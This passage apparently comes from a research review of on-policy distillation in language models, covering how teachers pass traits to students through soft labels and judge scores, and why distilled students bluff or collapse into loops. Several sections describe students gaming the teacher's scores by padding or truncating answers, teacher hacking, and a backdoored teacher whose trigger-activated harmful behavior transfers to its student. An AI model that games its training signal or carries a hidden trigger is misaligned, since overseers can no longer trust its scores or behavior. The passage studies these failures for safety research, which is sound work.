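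Off-policy reverse KL is harder to explain, because the student learned Spanish even though the slope of the loss at the opening word is just as flat. Perhaps this is because the teacher's text puts the student in states where the Spanish has already started. In those states both models give Spanish words a substantial probability, and adjusting those probabilities could strengthen the student's general tendency to write Spanish. If so, on-policy training with reverse KL has two limitations when an action is rare for the student. It provides little training signal for the action itself, and the student seldom reaches the states that follow it.

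The experiments also differ in how often the student already showed the trait. The original Llama model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time on the requests tested, and Qwen2.5 already chose the harmful option in most ManagerBench scenarios. Both behaviors were far more common than Spanish in an English answer. These studies therefore do not show whether on-policy distillation would pass on a harmful behavior that the student almost never shows.

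The tests also differ in sensitivity. A student near an even split between two options can change its answer after a small shift in probability, while a student that writes English would need a very large shift before it wrote a Spanish sentence, so it may have moved slightly toward Spanish unnoticed. A better test would use one misaligned teacher with all four combinations of text and divergence, and measure the student's probabilities as well as its answers, but none of these groups ran one. Until someone does, the reconciliation is plausible but unproven, and the Spanish result is weak evidence that on-policy reverse KL would block a subtler disposition.

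### Soft labels

A teacher's *soft labels* are its full next-token probabilities, and its *hard labels* are the single tokens it writes. Soft labels can reveal a trait even where the text is unrelated to it. For example, a teacher trained to favor bears may give "bear" a slightly higher probability in the middle of a sentence about something else. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied this with small language models that had never been through chat training. They fine-tuned a teacher on documents describing the bear as people's favorite animal. The student then continued passages of ordinary text, and training moved its probabilities toward the teacher's, using reverse KL over the whole vocabulary. The researchers removed passages and continuations that mentioned bears or words associated with them.

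The students still acquired the preference, including many that did not share an initialization with their teacher. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, some from different families. By the end of training, transfer was not consistently stronger between identical models. Training on a few hundred distinct passages, reused many times, produced about 90 percent of the effect of training on 20,000 passages.

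Part of the explanation is that the teacher assigns higher probability to words related to the target animal. Tang and colleagues used a variant with forward KL that counted only the teacher's ten most probable tokens at each position. Words related to the animal appeared in that top ten more than a hundred times as often as in the original model's. Removing 43 animal names from the loss drastically reduced the transfer. Some of it survived in students that shared the teacher's starting model, but almost none did in a larger student with a different starting model. Screening the text cannot catch this signal, because the words never appear there. A developer could exclude known words from the loss, but there is no such list of words for a disposition such as accepting harm.

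The teacher's measured preference did not fully predict how much of it the student inherited. Teachers whose documents stated the preference at the beginning showed about the same preference for bears as teachers whose documents stated it at the end, but they passed on much less of it. A safety test that a teacher passes may therefore miss differences in what its students will learn.

The same study weakens two earlier explanations of subliminal learning from hard labels. With number lists, preferences passed between models with different starting weights and different pretraining data, so a shared start is not necessary, though it helps a great deal. When the models were identical, 97 percent of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical increase among those was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the pretraining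 data differed, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a model's weights with plain gradient descent, so LoRA is not necessary either.

Soft labels can also pass on ordinary mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that students leaned further toward the teacher's wrong predictions when the teacher's probabilities had more weight relative to the correct labels. Raising the distillation temperature significantly reduced how much the student resembled its teacher.

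### Judges that give only scores

Reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge gives the student even less information, a single number for each answer. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a trait can pass through those numbers. Their students were a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of numbers or invented syllables. The judge was a copy of the same model, instructed or fine-tuned to favor one animal. It scored each list by the log-probability it gave to the text, and training made the higher-scoring lists more likely.

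Kim and Choi ran each experiment in pairs that differed only in the judge's favorite animal. Let $B$ be how strongly the student prefers the first animal to the second, measured as a difference in log-probability. One small update with learning rate $\eta$ changes it by about

$$\Delta B\;\approx\;\eta\sum_{c}A(c)\,k(c)$$

where $A(c)$ is the score of list $c$ relative to the other lists for that prompt, and $k(c)$ measures how much making that list more likely also raises $B$. Most of the score reflects things that both judges agree on, such as correct format. The part that depends on the animal accounted for between 0.4 and 4 percent of the judges' total effect. It moves the student's preference if the lists that one judge scores slightly higher also tend to have a high $k$.

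Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, two failed a validity check. The preference transferred to the student in 17 of the other 46 at a false-discovery rate of 5 percent, and narrowly missed that threshold in one more. The shifts were small, typically multiplying the ratio between the two animals' probabilities by about 1.07, and the animals students named in sampled answers hardly ever changed. When the researchers trained students in two of the successful combinations using only the part of the score that both judges shared, the transfer disappeared, although the students changed about as much overall. This is good evidence that the small difference between the judges caused the transfer.

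Ten of those 18 combinations used a judge whose preference came from an instruction. The Spanish-speaking teacher's habit also came from an instruction, whereas the misaligned and harm-accepting teachers had theirs trained into their weights. The judge results make this difference a less likely explanation for why the Spanish habit did not pass to the student, since an instructed preference can evidently reach a student that trains only on its own text.

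Kim and Choi then replaced the judge's preference for an animal with one for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The students still wrote only syllables and numbers. In seven of twelve combinations, the students' preference for that kind of answer shifted at some point in training. By the end, six shifts were still detectable, four toward the judge's preference and two away from it. The students' answers changed in four of the seven. A judge's bad disposition can affect a student through scores alone, but the effect is much less predictable than in distillation.

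These scores were also more informative than the grades judges usually give. They were log-probabilities, which are close to the signal in on-policy distillation and can reflect tiny differences between texts that a grade from 1 to 10 would round away. Replacing the scores with ranks within each group of eight did not noticeably weaken the effect in the two combinations tested, but even these ranks separate answers that would often get the same grade.

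The researchers found no reliable transfer in any single combination when the judge came from the other model family or was a larger, 8-billion-parameter model. These judges still scored lists differently depending on their favorite animal, but they gave higher scores to lists that had little effect on this student's preference. Using an unrelated judge may therefore protect a student whose only feedback is a score. Using an unrelated teacher did not protect the students of Tang and Yen or most of those of Tang and colleagues, whose teachers supplied a probability for every piece of text.

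## When the teacher must judge situations it has never met

The case for on-policy distillation, like the guarantees for DAgger, assumes that the teacher gives good answers in every situation the student reaches. Li Jiang (2026) argues in the blog post *On-Policy Distillation: Promise, Pitfalls, and Prospects* that the method shifts the problem of unfamiliar text from the student to the teacher. The student trains on text like its own, but the teacher has to judge text unlike anything it would write.

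### How fluent mistakes earn good scores

A teacher's probabilities predict how a text will continue, and a mistaken text often continues with more of the same mistake. Suppose a student answering a legal question has named a court case that does not exist and has just written "the court held that". The teacher never invents cases, but the natural continuation here is a ruling. The teacher might give the word "landlords" a probability of 0.4 where the student gave 0.3, so the token's score is $\ln(0.4/0.3)\approx +0.29$. If the student instead writes "Actually" to begin withdrawing the case, the teacher might give that word 0.0001 and the student 0.01, for a score of −4.6. The tokens in the case's name probably scored badly, so training would still discourage the student from inventing cases. But once the student has invented one, training would make the invented ruling more likely and the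 correction less likely.

Jiang writes that in a state the teacher has never met, it splits its probability among steps that steer back toward its usual reasoning, steps that carry on from what the student wrote, and steps that are plausible but unhelpful.

Repetition is an extreme case. In *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the share of a student's answers containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8 to 48.4 percent during on-policy distillation on mathematics problems. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The researchers took loops from the student's answers, varied the number of repetitions and compared the student's and teacher's predictions for the tokens that followed. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between the two models by a factor of 63. When the teacher continued these texts itself, always choosing its most probable token, it repeated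 the loop in 93 percent of cases.

A student can therefore agree closely with its teacher and still produce nonsense, and close agreement may also leave it little to learn. When Yu and colleagues trained a student only on the 60 percent of positions where it already agreed most with the teacher, its average score on nine mathematics tests rose from 6.9 to 7.2. Training instead on the 20 percent where the two disagreed most raised it to 14.6.

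The teacher's advice also gets worse as the answer gets longer. Li and colleagues, in their study of which teachers help, collected student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. Handing over to the teacher raised accuracy by 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens of student text, but by only 2 points after 16,000. Part of this decline may be because the student's text had largely settled the answer by then. But training showed a similar pattern. Students with a limit of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens per answer did best, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the student's choices became erratic first at the ends of its answers, then progressively earlier.

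Jiang argues that even a perfect teacher could not show the student a full recovery. If the teacher in the legal example gives "Actually" a high probability, training can make that word more likely, but the text that follows it in training is still whatever the student wrote, which is usually the invented ruling. The student learns to begin a correction but gets no practice finishing one. Most implementations weight each token by its own score alone. The exact gradient for a whole answer would also include the scores of all later tokens, which would make it much noisier. Adding them would not help here, because the later scores still belong to the failed continuation.

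### One teacher that favors correct answers and one that favors loops

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, study these scores as a problem in reinforcement learning. At any state, the negative of the reverse KL splits into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_T\big)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_T(a\mid s)\big]+\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$$

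The first part is a reward equal to the teacher's log-probability for what the student does. The second part, the entropy $\mathcal{H}$, is a bonus for varied choices by the student. On-policy distillation is therefore reinforcement learning with the teacher as the reward model, and reward models can give high scores to bad behavior.

The researchers compared two teacher-student pairs. In the first, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which its developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same model that served as the student. In the second, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not been trained as an assistant. The table shows how the models did on three years of the AIME mathematics competition.

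| Model | Correct | Average length in tokens | Answers cut off at the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

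The first student gained 16.2 points and came to resemble its teacher. The second gained 5.2 points but almost never finished an answer, although its own teacher nearly always did.

The teachers' scores predicted this before training began. Cui and colleagues sorted each student's original answers into ten groups by the teacher's average score. When JustRL-1.5B was the teacher, answers in the higher-scoring groups were shorter and more often correct. When Qwen3-4B was the teacher, the highest-scoring groups contained the longest and most repetitive answers, and almost none were correct. The pattern was similar for larger Qwen3 teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters. Long, repetitive answers were rare at first, but training made them common.

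The training curves showed no sign of the collapse. The loss fell as smoothly in the collapsed run as in the successful one because the student was learning what the teacher's scores favored. Testing only the teacher's own answers would also have missed the problem, since Qwen3-4B never showed severe repetition when generating its own text. On-policy distillation depends on how well the teacher judges the student's text, and a teacher that behaves well can still judge it badly.

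Even in the successful run, the trained student solved no problem that the original student could not solve with enough attempts. After extra sampling and a manual check, the original student had solved 73 of the competition problems at least once, compared with 65 for the student trained with JustRL-1.5B as its teacher and 63 for the student of another teacher. Only the original student got extra attempts, so these counts do not show that training made any problem unsolvable. They do suggest that the teacher's scores mostly increased how often the student gave good answers it could already produce.

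### Two conditions for a useful teacher

Li and colleagues found that one of two conditions for successful on-policy distillation is that the teacher and student reason in compatible ways, which shows in the overlap between their most probable tokens. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers of roughly equal ability: the ordinary Qwen3-4B, and its base model after reinforcement learning. The second teacher had more overlap with the student at the start and produced the better student. The overlap became about the same for both teachers later in training, but the difference in the students' scores remained.

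The teacher must also have learned something that the student's earlier training did not cover. A 7-billion-parameter teacher did not improve a 1.5-billion-parameter student from the same training pipeline. When the same student learned from JustRL-1.5B, which scored slightly lower than the larger teacher, it closed more than 80 percent of the gap between itself and JustRL-1.5B.

The larger teacher failed even though it could tell the student's correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as JustRL-1.5B could. Given one of each, it scored the correct answer higher about 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for JustRL-1.5B. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger teacher's scores pushed the student in inconsistent directions at different tokens and partly canceled out, but they did not test this.

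A teacher that cannot tell them apart does more damage. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, define a teacher's *informativeness* as

$$\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}\big[\bar a\mid\text{correct}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\bar a\mid\text{wrong}\big]$$

where $\bar a$ is the average score per token in one of the student's answers. They compared four Qwen3 teachers with the same base student. For the strongest teacher, $\mathcal{I}$ stayed negative, which means that wrong answers scored higher on average, and its student remained near 2 percent on AIME 2025. The best student came from a weaker teacher whose informativeness started below zero and then rose above it. How badly the strongest teacher failed is unclear, because the main results in the same paper include a score of 13.5 percent for what appears to be the same combination. With a student that had already been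 through assistant training, the strongest teacher did better than the weaker one on three competitions out of four, though only one of the differences was large. Whether a teacher gives good guidance thus depends on whose text it is reading.

### Gaining score by changing length

Wang and colleagues also describe *length exploitation*, in which the student's average score rises because its answers get longer or shorter. Many implementations average the scores over the length of the answer, as MiniLLM does, and a student can exploit this by padding. If the substance of an answer ends at token $T_0$ with a total score of $A$, and filler with an average score of $\bar a_{\text{filler}}$ extends it to $T$ tokens, then

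$$\bar a=\frac{A}{T}+\frac{T-T_0}{T}\,\bar a_{\text{filler}}$$

Suppose a harmful passage in a 100-token reply has a total score of −40 and everything else scores zero. The average score per token is −0.4. If predictable text that also scores zero extends the reply to 2,000 tokens, the average is −0.02, and the push against the harmful passage is twenty times weaker.

An answer can also raise its average score by stopping early. The opening of a solution, such as a restatement of the problem, is easy to predict and tends to score well, while the reasoning that follows may not. If the opening averages higher than the full answer, training favors stopping there. Wang and colleagues observed one run in which answers grew to the maximum length and another in which the student came to write only short, safe openings. Accuracy fell in both runs while the average score kept rising.

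### Teacher hacking on a fixed dataset

An earlier study seems to point the other way. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) found that offline training led the student to exploit its teacher's errors and that newly generated text prevented this. They define *teacher hacking* as a stage of training in which the student keeps getting closer to the teacher but further from the behavior the teacher was meant to approximate.

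This is normally impossible to measure, because nobody has the ideal behavior in the form of probabilities. The researchers therefore used a third model with 3 billion parameters, the *oracle*, as a substitute. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million first learned from a small set of the oracle's answers. The teacher then summarized 200,000 news articles, and the student trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities for those summaries, going through the same set 50 times.

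On held-out articles, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also have stopped getting closer to the teacher on these articles. The distance from the oracle did not rise when either the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for each pass, or during the first one to three passes over the fixed data. The results were similar for translation and instruction following, and with reverse KL in place of forward KL.

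Variety in the data seems to be the main reason. Using fewer articles with more summaries of each, while keeping the total number of summaries constant, made the hacking worse. Enlarging the dataset with two or three summaries for every article reduced it. When the student wrote 10 percent of the training text, its distance from the oracle leveled off instead of rising, and at 50 percent the hacking disappeared. Developers without an oracle can watch the student's distance from the teacher for signs of hacking. With fresh text, this distance shrank along a straight line on logarithmic axes, but in the offline runs it departed from that line when the hacking began.

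Yet fresh text alone does not protect a student, since Cui and colleagues' student collapsed even though it wrote new answers throughout training. The two findings concern different errors. A fixed dataset is a limited sample of what the teacher would write, and a student that sees it 50 times learns the quirks of that sample. New text avoids this problem, whoever writes it. The collapse came from the teacher's scores in states it could not judge reliably, and a student that writes its own text keeps producing more of those states.

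This second problem was unlikely to appear in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiments. Their student had already trained on the oracle's answers, so its text was probably not very unusual for the teacher, and a summary is much shorter than a competition solution. Their student also learned from the teacher's full probabilities, while Cui and colleagues used one sampled token at a time with reverse KL, the divergence that Piskorz and colleagues found more sensitive to where the text comes from.

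Fresh text helped in the summarization experiment because the teacher approximated the oracle fairly well, so a student that moved closer to the teacher usually moved closer to the oracle too. If the teacher had a stable habit that the oracle lacked, such as flattering the author of every article, the student would learn that habit more accurately from fresh text.

### Limiting extreme scores

The simplest remedy is to clip each token's score. The score has no lower limit, so a few tokens to which the teacher gives almost no probability can dominate an update. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the 1 percent of tokens with the most negative scores supplied nearly half of the gradient. Hard clipping replaces every score beyond a set limit with the limit itself. Wang and colleagues also tried a gentler version, which replaces a score $a$ with $\mathrm{sign}(a)\log(1+|a|)$ and so keeps the order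 of the scores. For negative scores, Yu and colleagues use $2(e^{a/2}-1)$, which never falls below −2. The table shows each method's effect on a mild, a moderate and an extreme score, with −5 as an example clipping limit.

| Original score | Hard clipping at −5 | Logarithmic compression | Yu and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| −2 | −2 | −1.10 | −1.26 |
| −13.1 | −5 | −2.65 | −2.00 |

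Wang and colleagues found modest improvements in their experiments. With a teacher similar to the student, the average over seven mathematics tests was 28.1 without any limit, 28.6 with clipping and 30.4 with compression. With a stronger and less similar teacher, it was 26.7 without any limit, 28.1 with clipping and 26.8 with compression. The researchers think that extreme scores from a less similar teacher are mostly noise, which clipping removes and compression partly keeps. In one version of their abstract they write that these measures eliminate length exploitation, and in another only that they alleviate it.

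Clipping keeps a score's sign, so it cannot correct a score whose sign is wrong. In the legal example, compression would shrink the penalty for "Actually" from −4.6 to −1.7 and leave the invented ruling with a small positive score. It also doesn't help with loops, because the scores there are already close to zero.

Clipping is also a weak defense against a *backdoored* teacher, one trained to behave harmfully whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. In an experiment Song and Zheng describe, some of the distillation prompts contained the trigger. A student that started without the backdoor learned the harmful response to the trigger, while also becoming more likely to refuse harmful requests that lacked it. Clipping delayed the backdoor's transfer in some of the Qwen2.5 models tested but did not reliably prevent it as training continued.

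Yu and colleagues' method, TIDE, combines their formula with a second correction for tokens that the teacher rates as probable but the student rarely samples. At the positions where the student's predictions are furthest from the teacher's, TIDE trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens. With Qwen3-8B teaching the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, ordinary on-policy distillation left the average score at 6.9, and TIDE raised it to 20.3. Answers shrank from about 22,400 tokens to 7,300. But TIDE assumes that the teacher's predictions at each position are reliable. A student trained this way would also more easily pick up bad habits that it would never have shown by itself.

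### Choosing which answers to train on

Developers can also keep strange text out of training. Cui and colleagues repeated the collapsed run but ignored every answer that reached the length limit. Answer length grew at first, as before, but then recovered. By the end, only about a tenth of the answers were used for training, yet the average score on four competitions rose from 10.2 to 13.2. The gain was 2.6 points with a 30-billion-parameter teacher but only 0.5 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

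A round of SFT on the teacher's answers before on-policy training worked better. The student then rarely wrote the loops that the teacher scored highly, never collapsed, and reached 16.4. Li and colleagues, who had trained this starting model on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, also found that starting from it made training more stable and improved the final result. But SFT can also pass on flaws in the teacher's values.

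*Reward-Aligned On-Policy Distillation* (RA-OPD) filters answers by whether the teacher's opinion agrees with the facts. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, describe the following procedure:

1. The student writes an answer to each question.
2. The teacher scores every token, and the program averages the scores to get $G$.
3. A verifier checks the final answer and sets $R=1$ if it is right and $R=0$ if it is wrong.
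4. The program keeps the answer only if $(2R-1)\,G\ge 0$.
5. Ordinary on-policy distillation continues on the answers that remain.

| Final answer | Teacher's average score | Effect of training on it | RA-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Positive | More likely | Keeps it |
| Right | Negative | Less likely | Drops it |
| Wrong | Positive | More likely | Drops it |
| Wrong | Negative | Less likely | Keeps it |

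Compared with standard on-policy distillation, RA-OPD raised the average over seven mathematics tests from 40.7 to 45.9 for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 44.3 to 49.4 for an 8-billion-parameter student. The score of a student from another model family rose from 64.4 to 69.3. The method needs no extra answers from the student or work from the teacher.

The rule has a weakness when the teacher and student differ greatly. The summed token scores of a student's own answers average to the negative of the reverse KL, so they cannot be positive on average. A very different teacher may give negative scores to nearly every answer, and RA-OPD would then drop most of the right answers and keep most of the wrong ones. An older method, Uni-OPD, avoids this by requiring only that right answers score higher than wrong answers to the same question. But it needs several attempts per question and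 cannot compare them if all are right or all are wrong. RA-OPD still did better than Uni-OPD in these tests, where the teachers were closely related to their students.

### Letting the teacher take over

If the teacher writes part of the text, it can show the student how to finish a correction. The DAgger-style method for software agents does this by mixing student and teacher turns. Jiang describes two methods that do it within a single answer. In SKD, the student proposes tokens and the teacher replaces those it rates poorly. In Trajectory-Refined Distillation, the student completes its answer, then trains on the teacher's rewrite, which keeps the useful parts and as much of the student's style as possible. In the legal example, the rewrite could leave the invented case in, withdraw it in the next sentence, and then answer the question from real law.

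Both methods take more computation, and both can fail. A teacher that steps in after a misleading passage may be misled as easily as one that only scores it. If it steps in too often, the teacher writes most of the text, and the student no longer trains on the states it will reach alone. A rewrite can fix only the mistakes that the teacher can recognize.

### Why values are harder to protect

Among these remedies, RA-OPD and Uni-OPD need an outcome that a verifier can check. Clipping uses only the scores, masking long answers uses only a token count, and warm-up training and takeovers use only the teacher. Of these sources, only the verifier provides independent information about whether an answer is good. The other remedies make the teacher's signal cleaner or keep the student in situations where the teacher is competent, so if the teacher has a bad disposition, they may make the student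 copy it more faithfully.

A program can check some kinds of good conduct. With an answer key, it can detect when a student abandons a correct answer because the user insisted, and it can count refusals of requests the developer has already labeled harmful. Honesty and borderline refusals are much harder to check. A language model could judge these, but the student could then learn the judge's errors, and the judge would face the same unfamiliar text as the teacher.

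Filtering may fail even with a good judge. Applied to safety, RA-OPD would drop the harmful answers that a misaligned teacher rated highly. But discarding the student's bad answers made no difference in Askin and colleagues' experiment, so a pass-or-fail check would probably keep the answers that transmit the teacher's disposition.

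## When the teacher knows more than the student

Even a teacher with good values and reliable scores can train a student to bluff. Suppose a large model tells a user that a minor treaty dates from 1721. The statement is honest because the model knows the date. If a small student learns to reproduce the statement without knowing the date, it practices naming a precise year in a confident tone. When asked about another obscure treaty, it will probably make up a year.

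### One hidden bit

Suppose a customer asks an assistant which of two warehouses, A or B, holds a parcel. The teacher can see the tracking record, so it names the right warehouse and then gives directions to it. The student sees only the question, and the parcel is equally likely to be in either warehouse.

In offline imitation, half of the recorded replies name A and half name B. The student minimizes its loss by naming each half the time, which leaves a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats that no further training can reduce. Saying "I don't know" with probability $u$ would raise the loss by $-\ln(1-u)$, because the teacher never says it. The directions in the recordings always match the warehouse just named, so once the student has written "A", it confidently sends the customer to A. It treats its own guess as evidence of the right warehouse, although only the teacher's "A" was evidence.

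In on-policy imitation, the student writes "A" and the teacher, which can see the record, supplies what should come next. Half the time the parcel is in B and the teacher contradicts the student, assuming it doesn't continue the mistake, as teachers sometimes do on unfamiliar text. Over many parcels, the student learns to follow "A" with directions to A half the time and a switch to B the other half. It no longer treats its guess as evidence of where the parcel is, but when it switches to B, it is still guessing.

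| | Offline student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | A or B, 50% each | A or B, 50% each |
| After writing "A", continues as if A were true | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that A is true | 50% | 50% |
| Says "I don't know" | Never | Never |

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove a general version of this result for forward KL. Let $U$ be the teacher's extra information, $q_U$ the teacher's policy given that information, and $\bar q$ the average policy that a student without $U$ can imitate, as in the penicillin example. For any student $\pi$,

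$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_U\Vert\pi)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_U\Vert\bar q)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\Vert\pi)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the 0.69 nats in the parcel example. Training can shrink only the second term, which is already zero when the student guesses evenly. They also construct tasks of $T$ steps in which the informed teacher always succeeds but $\bar q$ matches the untrained student. Distillation then leaves the student unchanged, and it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or about 0.2 percent for ten steps.

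The reverse-KL target is instead a geometric average, proportional to $\exp(\mathbb{E}[\log q_U])$. Suppose the teacher gives the right warehouse a probability of 0.9899, "I don't know" 0.01 and the wrong warehouse 0.0001. The forward-KL student should say "I don't know" 1 percent of the time, but the reverse-KL student should say it 33 percent of the time, because it is the only answer whose probability never drops to 0.0001. This is a fragile way to teach honesty, because the 33 percent falls to 0.5 percent if the teacher gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.0001 instead. Reverse KL is also slow to teach a phrase that the student rarely uses.

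### Delusions in sequence models

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the false inference a *self-delusion* and trace it to a confusion between observing an action and choosing it. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact and $a$ the action. If an informed expert chose $a$, the action is evidence about $\theta$. If the student chose it without knowing $\theta$, it is not:

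$$P(\theta\mid a)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta),\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=P(\theta)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an *intervention*, an action caused by something other than the expert's reasoning. A model that has learned only to predict experts computes the first formula even when it is acting itself.

They illustrate the damage with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert picks the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that treats its own choice as the expert's multiplies its odds that the chosen machine is the best one by 6. A failure to pay out divides those odds by only 3, so they double even after a losing pull. This imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions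 found the best machine in all three.

Only the user's words give a chatbot evidence about the hidden fact, but the chatbot's own earlier words are tokens in the same text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food bot that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has twice said that the menu is tacos. If the conversation reveals the hidden fact clearly enough, the two formulas give nearly the same answer and the problem disappears. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies the argument to agents built from language models, which may predict an expert well and still act much less capably.

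Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy in which the student acts and the expert then reveals what it would have done next. DAgger uses a similar procedure for a different reason. It corrects for unfamiliar states, and its advantage shrinks as the student learns to predict the expert exactly. When the expert has information the student lacks, the bias from cloning remains no matter how capable the student is or how much data it has. This does not contradict Foster and colleagues' defense of cloning, because their guarantee assumes that the student could learn the teacher's policy, which is impossible when that policy depends on something the student never sees.

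Ortega and colleagues left the offline case open. Even a dataset of every possible conversation would not be enough to solve it, because if the student says "A" where the recorded teacher said "B", switching to a recording that begins with "A" also means switching to a different parcel.

*Causal confusion* is a related failure in which the student can observe the real cause of the teacher's action but learns to respond to something else that accompanies the action. A common example is a student model that learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking when the light is on fits the recordings almost perfectly, but a student that has learned this rule never starts braking on its own. On-policy labels can fix this, since the teacher will label many states "brake" when the light is off, but they can't supply information that the student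 has no way to observe.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) applies a practical rule from robotics to language models. A teacher can safely use extra information if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. One driving system learned from a teacher that saw the exact layout of the road, and this worked because the student could recover the layout from its camera. Weihs and colleagues showed that imitation can produce provably poor policies when the student cannot recover the information, a problem they called the *imitation gap*. The parcel student cannot recover its teacher's extra information unless someone gives it a way to look up the record.

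### Facts the student does not know

A large teacher's knowledge is also hidden information, stored in its weights instead of its prompt. Leo Gao argued in 2021 that behavior cloning would therefore produce miscalibrated models, and John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg later raised the same concern. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this concern on one of Google's PaLM 2 models in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each factual question 170 times, with varied prompts, and classified a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts.

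The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done little harm. After 50 passes, the model had memorized them and got worse at questions it could previously answer. In a run that used only unknown facts, accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from 95.6 percent at the early stopping point to 55.8 percent. The model also got worse at kinds of question not in the training data, which suggests that it had learned a general habit of answering without knowing.

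Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" reduced the harm. The table gives the results for a dataset in which half the facts were unknown.

| Answers to unknown questions | Passes | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 50 | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
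| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabeling removed more than half of the wrong answers but also some right ones. The experiment covered one model and short factual answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to long replies, but two other results that Gekhman and colleagues cite are consistent with it. Lin and colleagues found that training a model on text from a version of itself that could look things up made it less factual than training it on text from the ordinary version. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model is given a question it cannot answer, it imitates the responses in its training data to questions of that sort. A later study by Sun and colleagues, summarized in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), found that newly learned answers also became more likely in unrelated contexts.

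### Copied confidence

A model is *calibrated* if it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Copying a calibrated teacher does not make a student calibrated. Suppose the teacher claims 90 percent confidence on a set of questions and answers 90 percent of them correctly. A student that claims the same confidence but answers only 60 percent correctly is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

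An overconfident teacher adds to its student's overconfidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher answering algebra questions had an average confidence of 74.5 percent and an accuracy of 44.7 percent. Its student had 48 percent confidence and 26.6 percent accuracy. A new student, trained on labels from a small classifier that read the teacher's internal activations, had 35.5 percent confidence and 29.4 percent accuracy, a much smaller gap. The teacher's activations apparently contained a better estimate of its uncertainty than its answers did. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) reports that students of better-calibrated teachers had smaller calibration errors on unfamiliar data.

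Training on sampled text can also narrow a student's uncertainty. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), ten small students each learned from a GPT-2 teacher's answers to biomedical questions, with one answer per question, and their predictions varied less than the teacher's. There is less evidence for agents that take many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found little testing of whether calibration survives distillation into smaller agents, and it expects the calibration gap to grow with task length.

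### A teacher that has seen the solution

In *on-policy self-distillation*, the teacher and the student are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is extra information, such as a worked solution, a demonstration, an error message or a safety instruction. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the student attempts a mathematics problem, and a copy of the model that is given the solution scores each token of the attempt.

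The method needs no larger model and generates little text. It used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while the reinforcement learning it was compared with used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 36.7 to 43.9 percent on the AIME 2025 competition, although Robert and Qader note that this was its best checkpoint and that it finished at 41.1 percent.

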